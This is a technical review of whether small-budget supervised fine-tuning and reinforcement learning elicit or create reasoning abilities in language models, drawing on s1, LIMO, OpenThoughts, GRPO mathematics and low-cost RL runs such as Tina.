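# Low-budget fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as routes to large capability jumps

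## How models are changed after pretraining, and what would count as a new ability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything they do to the weights afterwards.

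Since early 2025, several projects have reported large gains from very small amounts of post-training. Some, such as s1 and LIMO, used about a thousand worked examples, while others spent a few dollars on reinforcement learning. The main dispute is whether such training only makes an ability the model already had in some form reliable, which researchers call elicitation, or can also add a new ability. The answer affects how far an AI system could improve itself with the same methods on hardware it cannot expand.

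### What pretraining leaves behind

Today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines on its fine-tuning experiments. This training makes them very good at continuing text, which is not the same as being good at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only pretraining. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it wrote "George W. Bush" and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar note about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained descendant of the same model, answered in two sentences and stopped. Both models had the fact available, but post-training changed what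 the model did with it.

Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to format its answers and follow instructions, preference tuning adjusts the style of its answers to match human judgements, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises its scores on tasks that a program can check. Preference tuning plays little part in the cases that follow.

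"Base model" strictly means a model that has had only pretraining, but many papers use it for whatever model the training under study started from. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses pretrained-only models as the starting point for mathematics and instruction-tuned ones for code. The starting model affects the size of the gain, because a pretrained-only model may lose points merely by rambling or putting its answer in the wrong place, and any training that fixes this will look powerful.

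### Learning from examples and learning from verdicts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict, token by token, the text of example answers. With $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the example answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\theta$ for the weights, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The next token in the example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the model most where the example differs from what the model would have written.

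The formula is the same whether the examples were written by a person, found by a search program or generated by another model, a point Li and Liu (2026) rightly emphasise in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. In the reasoning cases, those outputs are mostly reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The same loss can therefore make a student model's existing behaviour more consistent or teach it something it would never have produced. SFT gives the student no way to discover a behaviour that is absent from the examples.

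Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check, the verifier, gives each a reward $r$ of 1 or 0: the final answer matches or it doesn't, the code passes its tests or it fails. The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r\,],$$

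where $D$ is the collection of problems and $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a source of attempts. In words, this is the model's average success rate when it answers each problem once. The verdict covers a whole attempt, so thousands of tokens may share a single yes or no.

Many runs also subtract a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $p_0$. Li and Liu write out the distribution that would be optimal under this penalty:

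$$q^*(y\mid x) \propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward $R$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward of 0 or 1, the odds of a correct answer rise about 22,000-fold, which turns a 2% success rate into 99.8% and a one-in-a-million answer into a 2% one. An answer with probability zero stays at zero. To move towards the optimum, the run has to sample the correct answer at least once. For a one-in-a-million answer, 64 attempts at a problem have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including it, so in practice the sampling budget limits improvement more than the optimum does.

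This argument has a gap because the formula treats each problem separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on problems that the model sometimes solves might therefore raise its chances on problems that it never solved. This has to be tested by experiment, and much of the later evidence bears on it.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the cheap reinforcement learning runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem (64 in that work), and each attempt $i$ receives a score relative to the rest of the group, its advantage:

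$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\cdot 6}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely and every token of the six failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A pointless step in a correct attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the key step.

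If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of size $G$ is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. When the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight are silent. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

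They also calculated how many attempts at a problem a group needs to give 95% of the signal that a very large group would give. The answer is 11 for a problem that the model solves half the time and 69 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Hard problems therefore need many more attempts, and a low-budget run does best on problems that the model already solves occasionally. Two common variants change this calculation. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO replaces groups in which every attempt gets the same score. With either variant, the model still learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

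### Changing fewer numbers

Both SFT and reinforcement learning can alter every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed, trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The inner dimension $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model.

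*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 8 as example sizes. The full matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while $B$ and $A$ hold 32,768 each, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the full matrix. At rank 1, they hold only 8,192 together. The product $BA$ is still a full-sized matrix, so every entry of $W$ can change, but the rank restricts the pattern of the changes.

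Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and with a rank of 4 they stored the finished change in 35 megabytes. They still had to hold the 350-gigabyte model in memory and run it. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. LoRA doesn't reduce the number of attempts that reinforcement learning has to generate, and each attempt still passes through the whole model.

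### Counting success over many attempts

Ordinary accuracy hides a difference that turns out to be central. Imagine two models that each score 2% on a test of 100 problems. One solves every problem 2% of the time; the other always solves the same two problems and never any of the rest. Researchers tell them apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

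$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 0.02$ and $k = 256$ this is $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$. So the first model's score climbs from 2% to over 99% when it has 256 attempts, while the second model stays at 2%. Rarer successes need larger budgets:

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@8 | pass@256 | pass@100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 99.4% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | ~100% |
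| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.3% | 63% |

In a real test nobody knows $p$, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates pass@k from $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$. If $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain a success. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula gives 0.44, and on average that method underestimates pass@k. The paper's programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

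Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt, so a high pass@256 is of little use to a person who wants one answer and can't check it. On problems with short numerical answers, some successes will be lucky guesses with faulty reasoning behind them. Scores also depend on the sampling settings. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature (little randomness in the choice of tokens) gave the best pass@1 and a much higher one gave the best pass@100. Yue and colleagues note that at an astronomically large $k$, even tokens drawn at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Pass@k is therefore informative only at values of $k$ that are practical to run. Within that range, Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions, a result that has shaped the debate.

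### Three meanings of "new ability"

Much of the disagreement arises because people who say that training gave a model a new ability may be making any of three claims.

An improvement after fine-tuning may mean that the model is more reliable and now gets right on the first attempt what it used to get right occasionally. Benchmark tables show this kind of improvement, and it matters most to most users. If the success rate on a problem rises from 2% to 80%, the model has become usable for that problem, even though it would nearly always have solved it at least once in 256 attempts before.

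A stronger claim is that the trained model solves problems on which the base model fails at any practical number of attempts. Li and Liu build their definitions on this idea. They use "accessible support" to mean the behaviours that a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, while creation changes the set. The definition needs these limits because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost every string of tokens, so without them hardly anything would count as new. Every claim of a new ability is therefore relative to a base model, a way of sampling, a check and a budget. For example, a problem with a success rate of 0.001%, as in the bottom row of the table, looks out of reach to someone who stops at 256 attempts but within reach to someone who can make 100,000.

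The third claim is that the model uses a method or piece of knowledge that was absent from its earlier training. No amount of sampling can establish this, because a model may fail to produce something that appeared many times in its training data. Establishing it requires knowing what the training data contained, and outsiders don't know this for most widely used models.

Experiments by Yuan and colleagues, discussed in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), show how far the meanings of "new ability" can diverge. The experimenters trained models on individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. To use invented numbers, suppose a model computes $f$ and $g$ correctly 98% of the time each before reinforcement learning but gets $f(g(x))$ right in none of 1,000 attempts, and afterwards gets it right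 70% of the time. The ability is new by the standard of reach, with a budget of 1,000 attempts. In content it is largely latent, because the model had already learned both functions and lacked only the step of chaining them.

Qu proposes measuring two things before training: whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible budget, and whether it can carry out the separate steps when given them one at a time. If it does both, training only has to amplify what the model can already do, and Qu expects pass@1 to rise a lot while pass@k at large $k$ barely moves. If it can do the steps but never the whole, the obstacle is composition, and pass@k should rise at large $k$ as well. If it can't do the steps, the model probably needs other data first, from SFT, distillation or further pretraining. The weak point is that, outside artificial tasks, somebody has to decide what the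 steps of a solution are. A model that solves a problem but fails the tests for its supposed steps may be solving it some other way.

The distinction also helps estimate how far training can raise a model's score. Suppose a base model solves 20% of problems in one attempt and 80% when given 256 attempts. If training only makes existing successes more reliable, the one-attempt score can approach 80% but should then stall, however long training continues. Scoring well above 80% would require training to expand the range of problems the model can solve.

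### What "low budget" leaves out

Headline costs usually cover only the computing time of the final, successful run. The largest cost they omit is pretraining, which may already have supplied some of the ability that a cheap run seems to add. Thinking Machines, for example, chose a Llama model for some of its experiments because the makers of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two popular families of open models, had pretrained them on data that makes them better at mathematics.

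The quoted cost of distillation leaves out the cost of building the teacher model. Training on a thousand reasoning traces is cheap, but a developer first had to build a model that could write them, and someone had to choose which thousand to use. Lambert estimates that making a leading model takes a team of tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing.

Reported costs also leave out failed and exploratory runs. Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) separately in every condition it tested, and found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Anyone who copies the recipe now pays for a single run and not for the search that produced it.

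Building a verifier also takes work. Checking a number against an answer key takes little effort once the key exists, but most tasks have no key. To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and built a sealed environment to keep untrusted code from doing damage. Even careful human labelling doesn't guarantee a sound check. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions.

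How much the omitted costs matter depends on who is training the model. Someone who downloads an open model pays nothing for its pretraining, so for them a few dollars may be close to the true price of the gain. A system that tries to improve itself has also already been pretrained, but it would have to pay for its own failed runs and find a verifier for each new kind of task, and it may have no stronger model to copy.

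## Cases with about a thousand worked examples

The best-known low-budget gains come from supervised fine-tuning on about a thousand examples. That number goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained-only Meta model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers. They collected 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves. The prompts varied widely, while the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

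Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same Meta model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it to behave as an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people.

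Two smaller experiments fit the hypothesis. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on up to 16 times as much data didn't improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations to the thousand single exchanges, the share of excellent replies in live conversations rose from 45% to 76%.

But most of this evidence is about style. People asked for things like parenting advice and recipes, and people voting on which answer they prefer favour a well-organised one. LIMA left open whether a thousand examples could make a model better at hard problems with a single correct answer.

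### s1: 59,000 questions cut to 1,000

That became a pressing question once OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, without publishing how it was made. Among the many attempts to reproduce it, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest recipe that worked. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a trace and an answer for each. Then they cut the collection down in three steps:

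- For quality, they dropped failed requests and badly formatted items, which left 51,581 questions.
- For difficulty, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, answered correctly. That left 24,496.
- For diversity, they sorted the questions by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000.

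They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the larger of the two Qwen models used as filters, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024 (a US school competition with 30 questions a year), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

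| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Selected 1,000, with longer thinking forced | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

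The model trained on the selected thousand examples answered four more AIME questions correctly than the one trained on the random thousand. Each question is worth 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 27 points. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gained one more question than the selected thousand, well within the noise. On MATH500, training on the random thousand produced 6.6 of the 9 points gained. Apparently, any thousand long traces would have produced much of the gain there, and careful selection mattered mainly on the hardest mathematics.

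The last row adds what Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing, a trick used at answer time. When the model produces the marker that ends its thinking, the program replaces the marker with "Wait", and the model continues, often rechecking its answer. This added 6.7 points on AIME, or two questions, so training accounts for about 23 of the 30 points gained. In the published paper's abstract, they report a lead over o1-preview of "up to 27%". That figure is relative, since the model scored 56.7% on AIME and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a gap of 12 points. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview stayed well ahead, with 73.3%.

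Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that their fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reuses the experiment, more firmly describes the ability as "latent in pretrained weights". The small amount of training makes this plausible, but a rise in first-attempt accuracy can't prove it, because a thousand long traces on hard problems contain a lot of mathematics, and the model might have learned some of it.

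### LIMO and its two premises

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain when so few examples should be enough. They trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples and, in the first version of the paper, reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. The abstract compares these scores with 6.5% and 59.2%, which came from a copy of the model they had fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with fairly plain solutions. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 16.5% and 79.4%, so the NuminaMath training had made it much worse.

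The same substitution also inflates the reported "40.5% absolute improvement" across ten benchmarks, which compares LIMO's average (72.8%) with that of the NuminaMath copy (32.3%). LIMO's gain over the starting model, which averages 49.9%, is 22.9 points, still large for 817 examples.

The two projects report different starting scores for the same model. Ye and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.5% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts per question, while the s1 comparison lists it at 26.7%, or 8 of 30 questions. Because these scores differ by about ten points, it is risky to read much into small differences between the two projects' results.

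The LIMO hypothesis holds that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from very few demonstrations if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the demonstrations show it, step by step, how to use that knowledge. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is, and a harder task does not necessarily require more of them.

To test the condition about knowledge, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and architecture, but its pretraining included less good mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, so the examples alone aren't enough. But the comparison uses only final scores, so it doesn't show whether the older model improved less or started lower. Alibaba also changed the later training between the two models, so they differ in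 more than mathematical knowledge. The newer model may also have seen some of the test questions, a separate concern that control experiments address.

To test the condition about demonstrations, the researchers sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five quality levels. The best solutions were well organised, explained the important steps and checked their own work often, while the worst only listed a few steps. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst. This supports the premise, but "quality" covers several things. Models trained on the better solutions also wrote longer answers, so some of the benefit may have come simply from more thinking.

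A third experiment suggests that hand-picking the solutions helped less than the paper's emphasis on curation implies. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 500 past AIME problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model. It scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on easier problems gave and within 6 points of the full LIMO set. Training on problems from the same competition probably helped, but this model also beat the others on MATH500, with 91.2%.

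The small dataset was not cheap to make. Ye and colleagues used a series of models, including R1, to filter a pool of tens of millions of problems down to 817. Strong models also generated many of the candidate solutions. The student model was trained on few examples because other systems had already filtered out nearly everything else.

### Smaller students

Both s1 and LIMO trained a 32-billion-weight model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, asked what happens further down the scale. They took 7,500 competition problems and had one teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, write long, reflective traces, and another, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write short solutions. Then they trained ten students on each set. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen2.5 students:

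| Student size (billions of weights) | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long traces worked less well than short ones for student models with up to 3 billion weights, but better by almost 14 points at 32 billion. In four Llama students, the advantage also shifted to long traces, between 3 and 8 billion weights. Replacing a small teacher with a large one had a similar but weaker effect, hurting the smallest students and helping most of the others.

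Model size may partly be a proxy for knowledge here. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that Alibaba specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than the general model of the same size. This fits the first LIMO premise, and is arguably better evidence for it than the Qwen1.5 comparison, because it compares two kinds of example within each student. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions partly remedied the problem, bringing the 3-billion-weight student to 45.9, above what either kind achieved alone.

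A thousand traces from the strongest available reasoning model may be a poor training set for a very small model, which also needs some easier material.

### More data still helps

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that scores kept rising as they scaled their recipes for fine-tuning data from 316 examples to 31,600. If fine-tuning only had to switch on an existing ability, the gains should level off after a modest number of examples. They ran over 1,000 experiments, mostly with 31,600 examples each, to compare ways of building a dataset for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples, which raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 8.0% to 53.3%. At matched sizes, their data also outperformed LIMO and s1.1, a successor to s1 that replaced the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

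The contrast with LIMO is greater for earlier models in the same line. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 15.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 16.5% that Ye and colleagues measured for the 32-billion-weight version. The smaller model scored 14.3% after training on 17,000 traces, 29.3% after 114,000 and 60.7% after about a million. The larger model had reached roughly that last score with 817 examples. The recipes and test set-ups differ, so the exact ratio means little, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models with similar first-attempt scores can evidently need very different amounts of training to reach a much higher score. The simplest explanation is that the larger model already had more ability for training to elicit.

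Work on AI agents, which act through tools over many steps, shows a similar need for many training examples. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-8B solved 24.3% of 100 software-repair tasks after training on 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. Pretraining data probably contains far fewer complete records of this kind of work than worked mathematics problems, which would leave less existing ability for a small dataset to bring out.

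The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless concludes that reasoning depends less on the quantity of fine-tuning data than on its structure and quality. It reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often sufficient and that adding more sometimes hurts. But its main examples of small datasets, s1 and LIMO, were used to train a strong 32-billion-weight student, and it also reports that weak models struggle to learn from long traces. The survey's conclusion is compatible with the OpenThoughts results if "sufficient" means enough for a large improvement, but those results count against the stronger claim that more data would add nothing.

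The number of examples also understates the amount of training. Zhou and colleagues trained their model on the same thousand examples 15 times, and Yu and colleagues cite studies in which too few passes over the data badly reduced the gains in reasoning.

### Choosing the thousand

Researchers still disagree about which examples to pick. Difficulty has the most consistent support. Both s1 and LIMO filtered for it, and Guha and colleagues gained about 4 to 6 points by keeping questions that a model rated as hard or answered at length. Support for diversity is mixed. In the s1 experiments, choosing for diversity alone did not change the AIME score. Guha and colleagues got better results from one or two good sources of questions than from sixteen, and could often replace new questions with more answers to existing ones without worse results.

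Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, presented a way to choose traces that takes less compute because it uses only the opening of each one. They add random noise to the model's weights and measure the resulting model's loss on the first 100 tokens, where the trace usually restates the problem. A high loss indicates a hard problem. To get variety, they measure the loss on the first 1,000 tokens at several altered versions of the model and group traces whose losses vary in similar ways. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, traces in the same group push the weights in similar directions during training, so drawing from every group avoids teaching the model the same thing repeatedly.

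With 1,000 examples chosen from 23,493 medical questions, the method beat the next-best one by 1.1 points for a Qwen model and 1.7 for a Llama model, and it processed far less text than the other methods. When Jin and colleagues removed every part of the method in turn, average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 54.1%. Good selection therefore added less than 4 points on a collection that others had already screened for difficulty and correct answers. That gain is useful to anyone building such a model, but it is much smaller than the gains s1 and LIMO reported from training itself.

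The token count excludes the training needed to set up the method. The altered versions of the model lie along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, and Jin and colleagues needed a fine-tuned model to find that direction. For the medical questions, they used one trained on the whole collection for 7,340 steps. A badly undertrained substitute gave worse results. Someone starting without a fine-tuned model would have to do much of the long training run before they could do the short one.

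### What a teacher's traces contribute

A trace can teach a student model a format to write in, a habit of checking its work, or new methods. If only the format mattered, training would still work when the content was wrong, and to a surprising extent it does. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues also cite work in which disrupting the order and structure of traces did more harm than corrupting their content.

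Guha and colleagues found something similar when filtering their data. Training on only the mathematics answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 61.4% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for a random selection of the same size. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trace that ends in the wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound steps. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, with a student score of 71.6% against 64.8%, even though R1 is stronger on several of the tests. If the student had mainly absorbed its teacher's knowledge, it should have learned more from R1. One possible reason is that QwQ's writing may be easier for the student to imitate, since both are Qwen models.

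Li and colleagues found that training had most shifted tokens such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which they describe as matters of speaking style. These words probably affect more than style, because in a reasoning trace "wait" tends to come just before the model rechecks a step. The budget-forcing result shows that the word can raise accuracy without any change to the weights, by prompting the model to continue.

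The case that the examples teach a habit of checking is stronger than the case that they teach only layout. The best solutions in the LIMO experiment differed from the worst partly in how often they verified a result, and Ye and colleagues show the trained model catching its own mistakes in unit conversions where the starting model left errors uncorrected. Yu and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained only on the shortest correct paths never learned to backtrack. Those models had seen correct, properly formatted reasoning but no examples of recovering from a mistake.

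LIMO also improved in subjects outside its training data. Its training examples were all mathematics, yet its score on GPQA rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, and it improved on Chinese-language exams although none of its examples were in Chinese. The 817 examples can hardly have taught the model graduate-level biology. The model much more likely learned to spend longer on a problem and check its work, and then applied this to knowledge it already had.

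This evidence doesn't rule out models learning new methods, particularly with more data. The 7-billion-weight model in the OpenThoughts experiments was still improving at a million examples, and it shouldn't need that many to learn a layout or a habit of saying "wait". The extra traces might have taught it new techniques or made it more reliable at ones it half knew, and first-attempt scores don't distinguish between the two. Yu and colleagues cite work on both sides, including studies in which fine-tuned models solved problems that the starting model missed even over many attempts. For a large model trained on a thousand examples, the evidence favours the view that it learns to work at greater length and check itself, rather than learning new mathematics.

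## Cases with cheap reinforcement learning

The student models in s1 and LIMO learned to write long, self-checking solutions by copying stronger models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model could learn to do this without examples to copy. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported that the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (Ip, Myers and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward scheme in which a program gave credit for a matching final answer and for the required layout, but did not grade the reasoning in between.

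*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), which presents the far smaller VibeThinker-1.5B, puts the post-training cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more polished version of R1-Zero, at $294,000. This figure excludes the pretraining of V3-Base. The sum is modest for a large company, but few university groups could spend that much or even load a model of that size, so university groups tried the method on small models instead.

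Researchers at UC Berkeley made one of the first attempts, TinyZero, within days. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and reported a cost of under $30. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. But Countdown requires only arithmetic and trial and error, so TinyZero didn't show how much such a small budget could improve a model's performance in competition mathematics.

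### The low-cost runs

| Run | Starting model | Training problems | Hardware | Stated cost | Score before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | – | under $30 | – |
| Single-problem run | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 8 A100 GPUs | – | MATH500: 36.0 → 73.6 |
| Tina (best model) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (**distilled**) | 7,000 | 2 L40S GPUs | $9 | AIME 2024: 23.3 → 43.3 |
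| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (**distilled**) | 7,000 | – | $42 | AIME 2024: 23.3 → 43.3 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (**distilled**) | 40,000 | 3,800 A100 hours | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 23.3 → 36.7 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (distilled during the run) | – | 3,900 H800 hours | $7,800 | AIME 2025: 4.6 → 74.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B (2026) | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (distilled during the run) | – | – | – | AIME 2026: 94.3 after |

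The AIME 2024 scores come from *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026), which retested the rival models with the same software. The 4.6% figure for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Cost estimates vary by source. *Tina* lists DeepScaleR at $3,629, while *Tiny Model, Big Logic* lists it at $4,500.

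Tina, Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR all began with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from R1. That model already solved 82.6% of MATH500, and the best Tina model solved 87.0%. R1-Zero, by contrast, had no prior fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The three runs therefore measure what a little reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already learned from a teacher to reason at length.

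### What nine dollars bought

Tina combined GRPO with LoRA at rank 32 and sampled only four attempts per problem. The $9 consists of $8 for training up to the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and $1 for testing it. A full pass through the problems cost $14. Testing all 17 checkpoints cost another $17, and those tests were needed to identify the best one. All the experiments in the paper cost $798 in total.

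The model got its headline score of 43.3% by solving 13 of 30 questions, with one try at each. The standard error from chance alone is about 9 points. The checkpoint saved 50 steps earlier solved 8 questions, and the one saved 50 steps later solved 6. The average across all 17 checkpoints is 32.5%.

The starting score is just as unreliable. When Wang, Asilis and colleagues ran the starting model ten times, it averaged 29.0% rather than 23.3%. A Tina model trained on DeepScaleR's data fell from 43.3% on a single run to an average of 37.0% over ten. Open-RS3 dropped from 43.3% to 30.0%, barely above the model it started from, while DeepScaleR stayed at 37%. The team estimates that repeating the tests moves the averages over all benchmarks by only about two points, and says its conclusions stand. That is reasonable for the averages, but on AIME 2024 the evidence supports a gain of perhaps 3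 to 8 points for Tina, not 20.

Verma (2026) reports the same problem in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about runs on one or a few GPUs. A ranking of models on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500.

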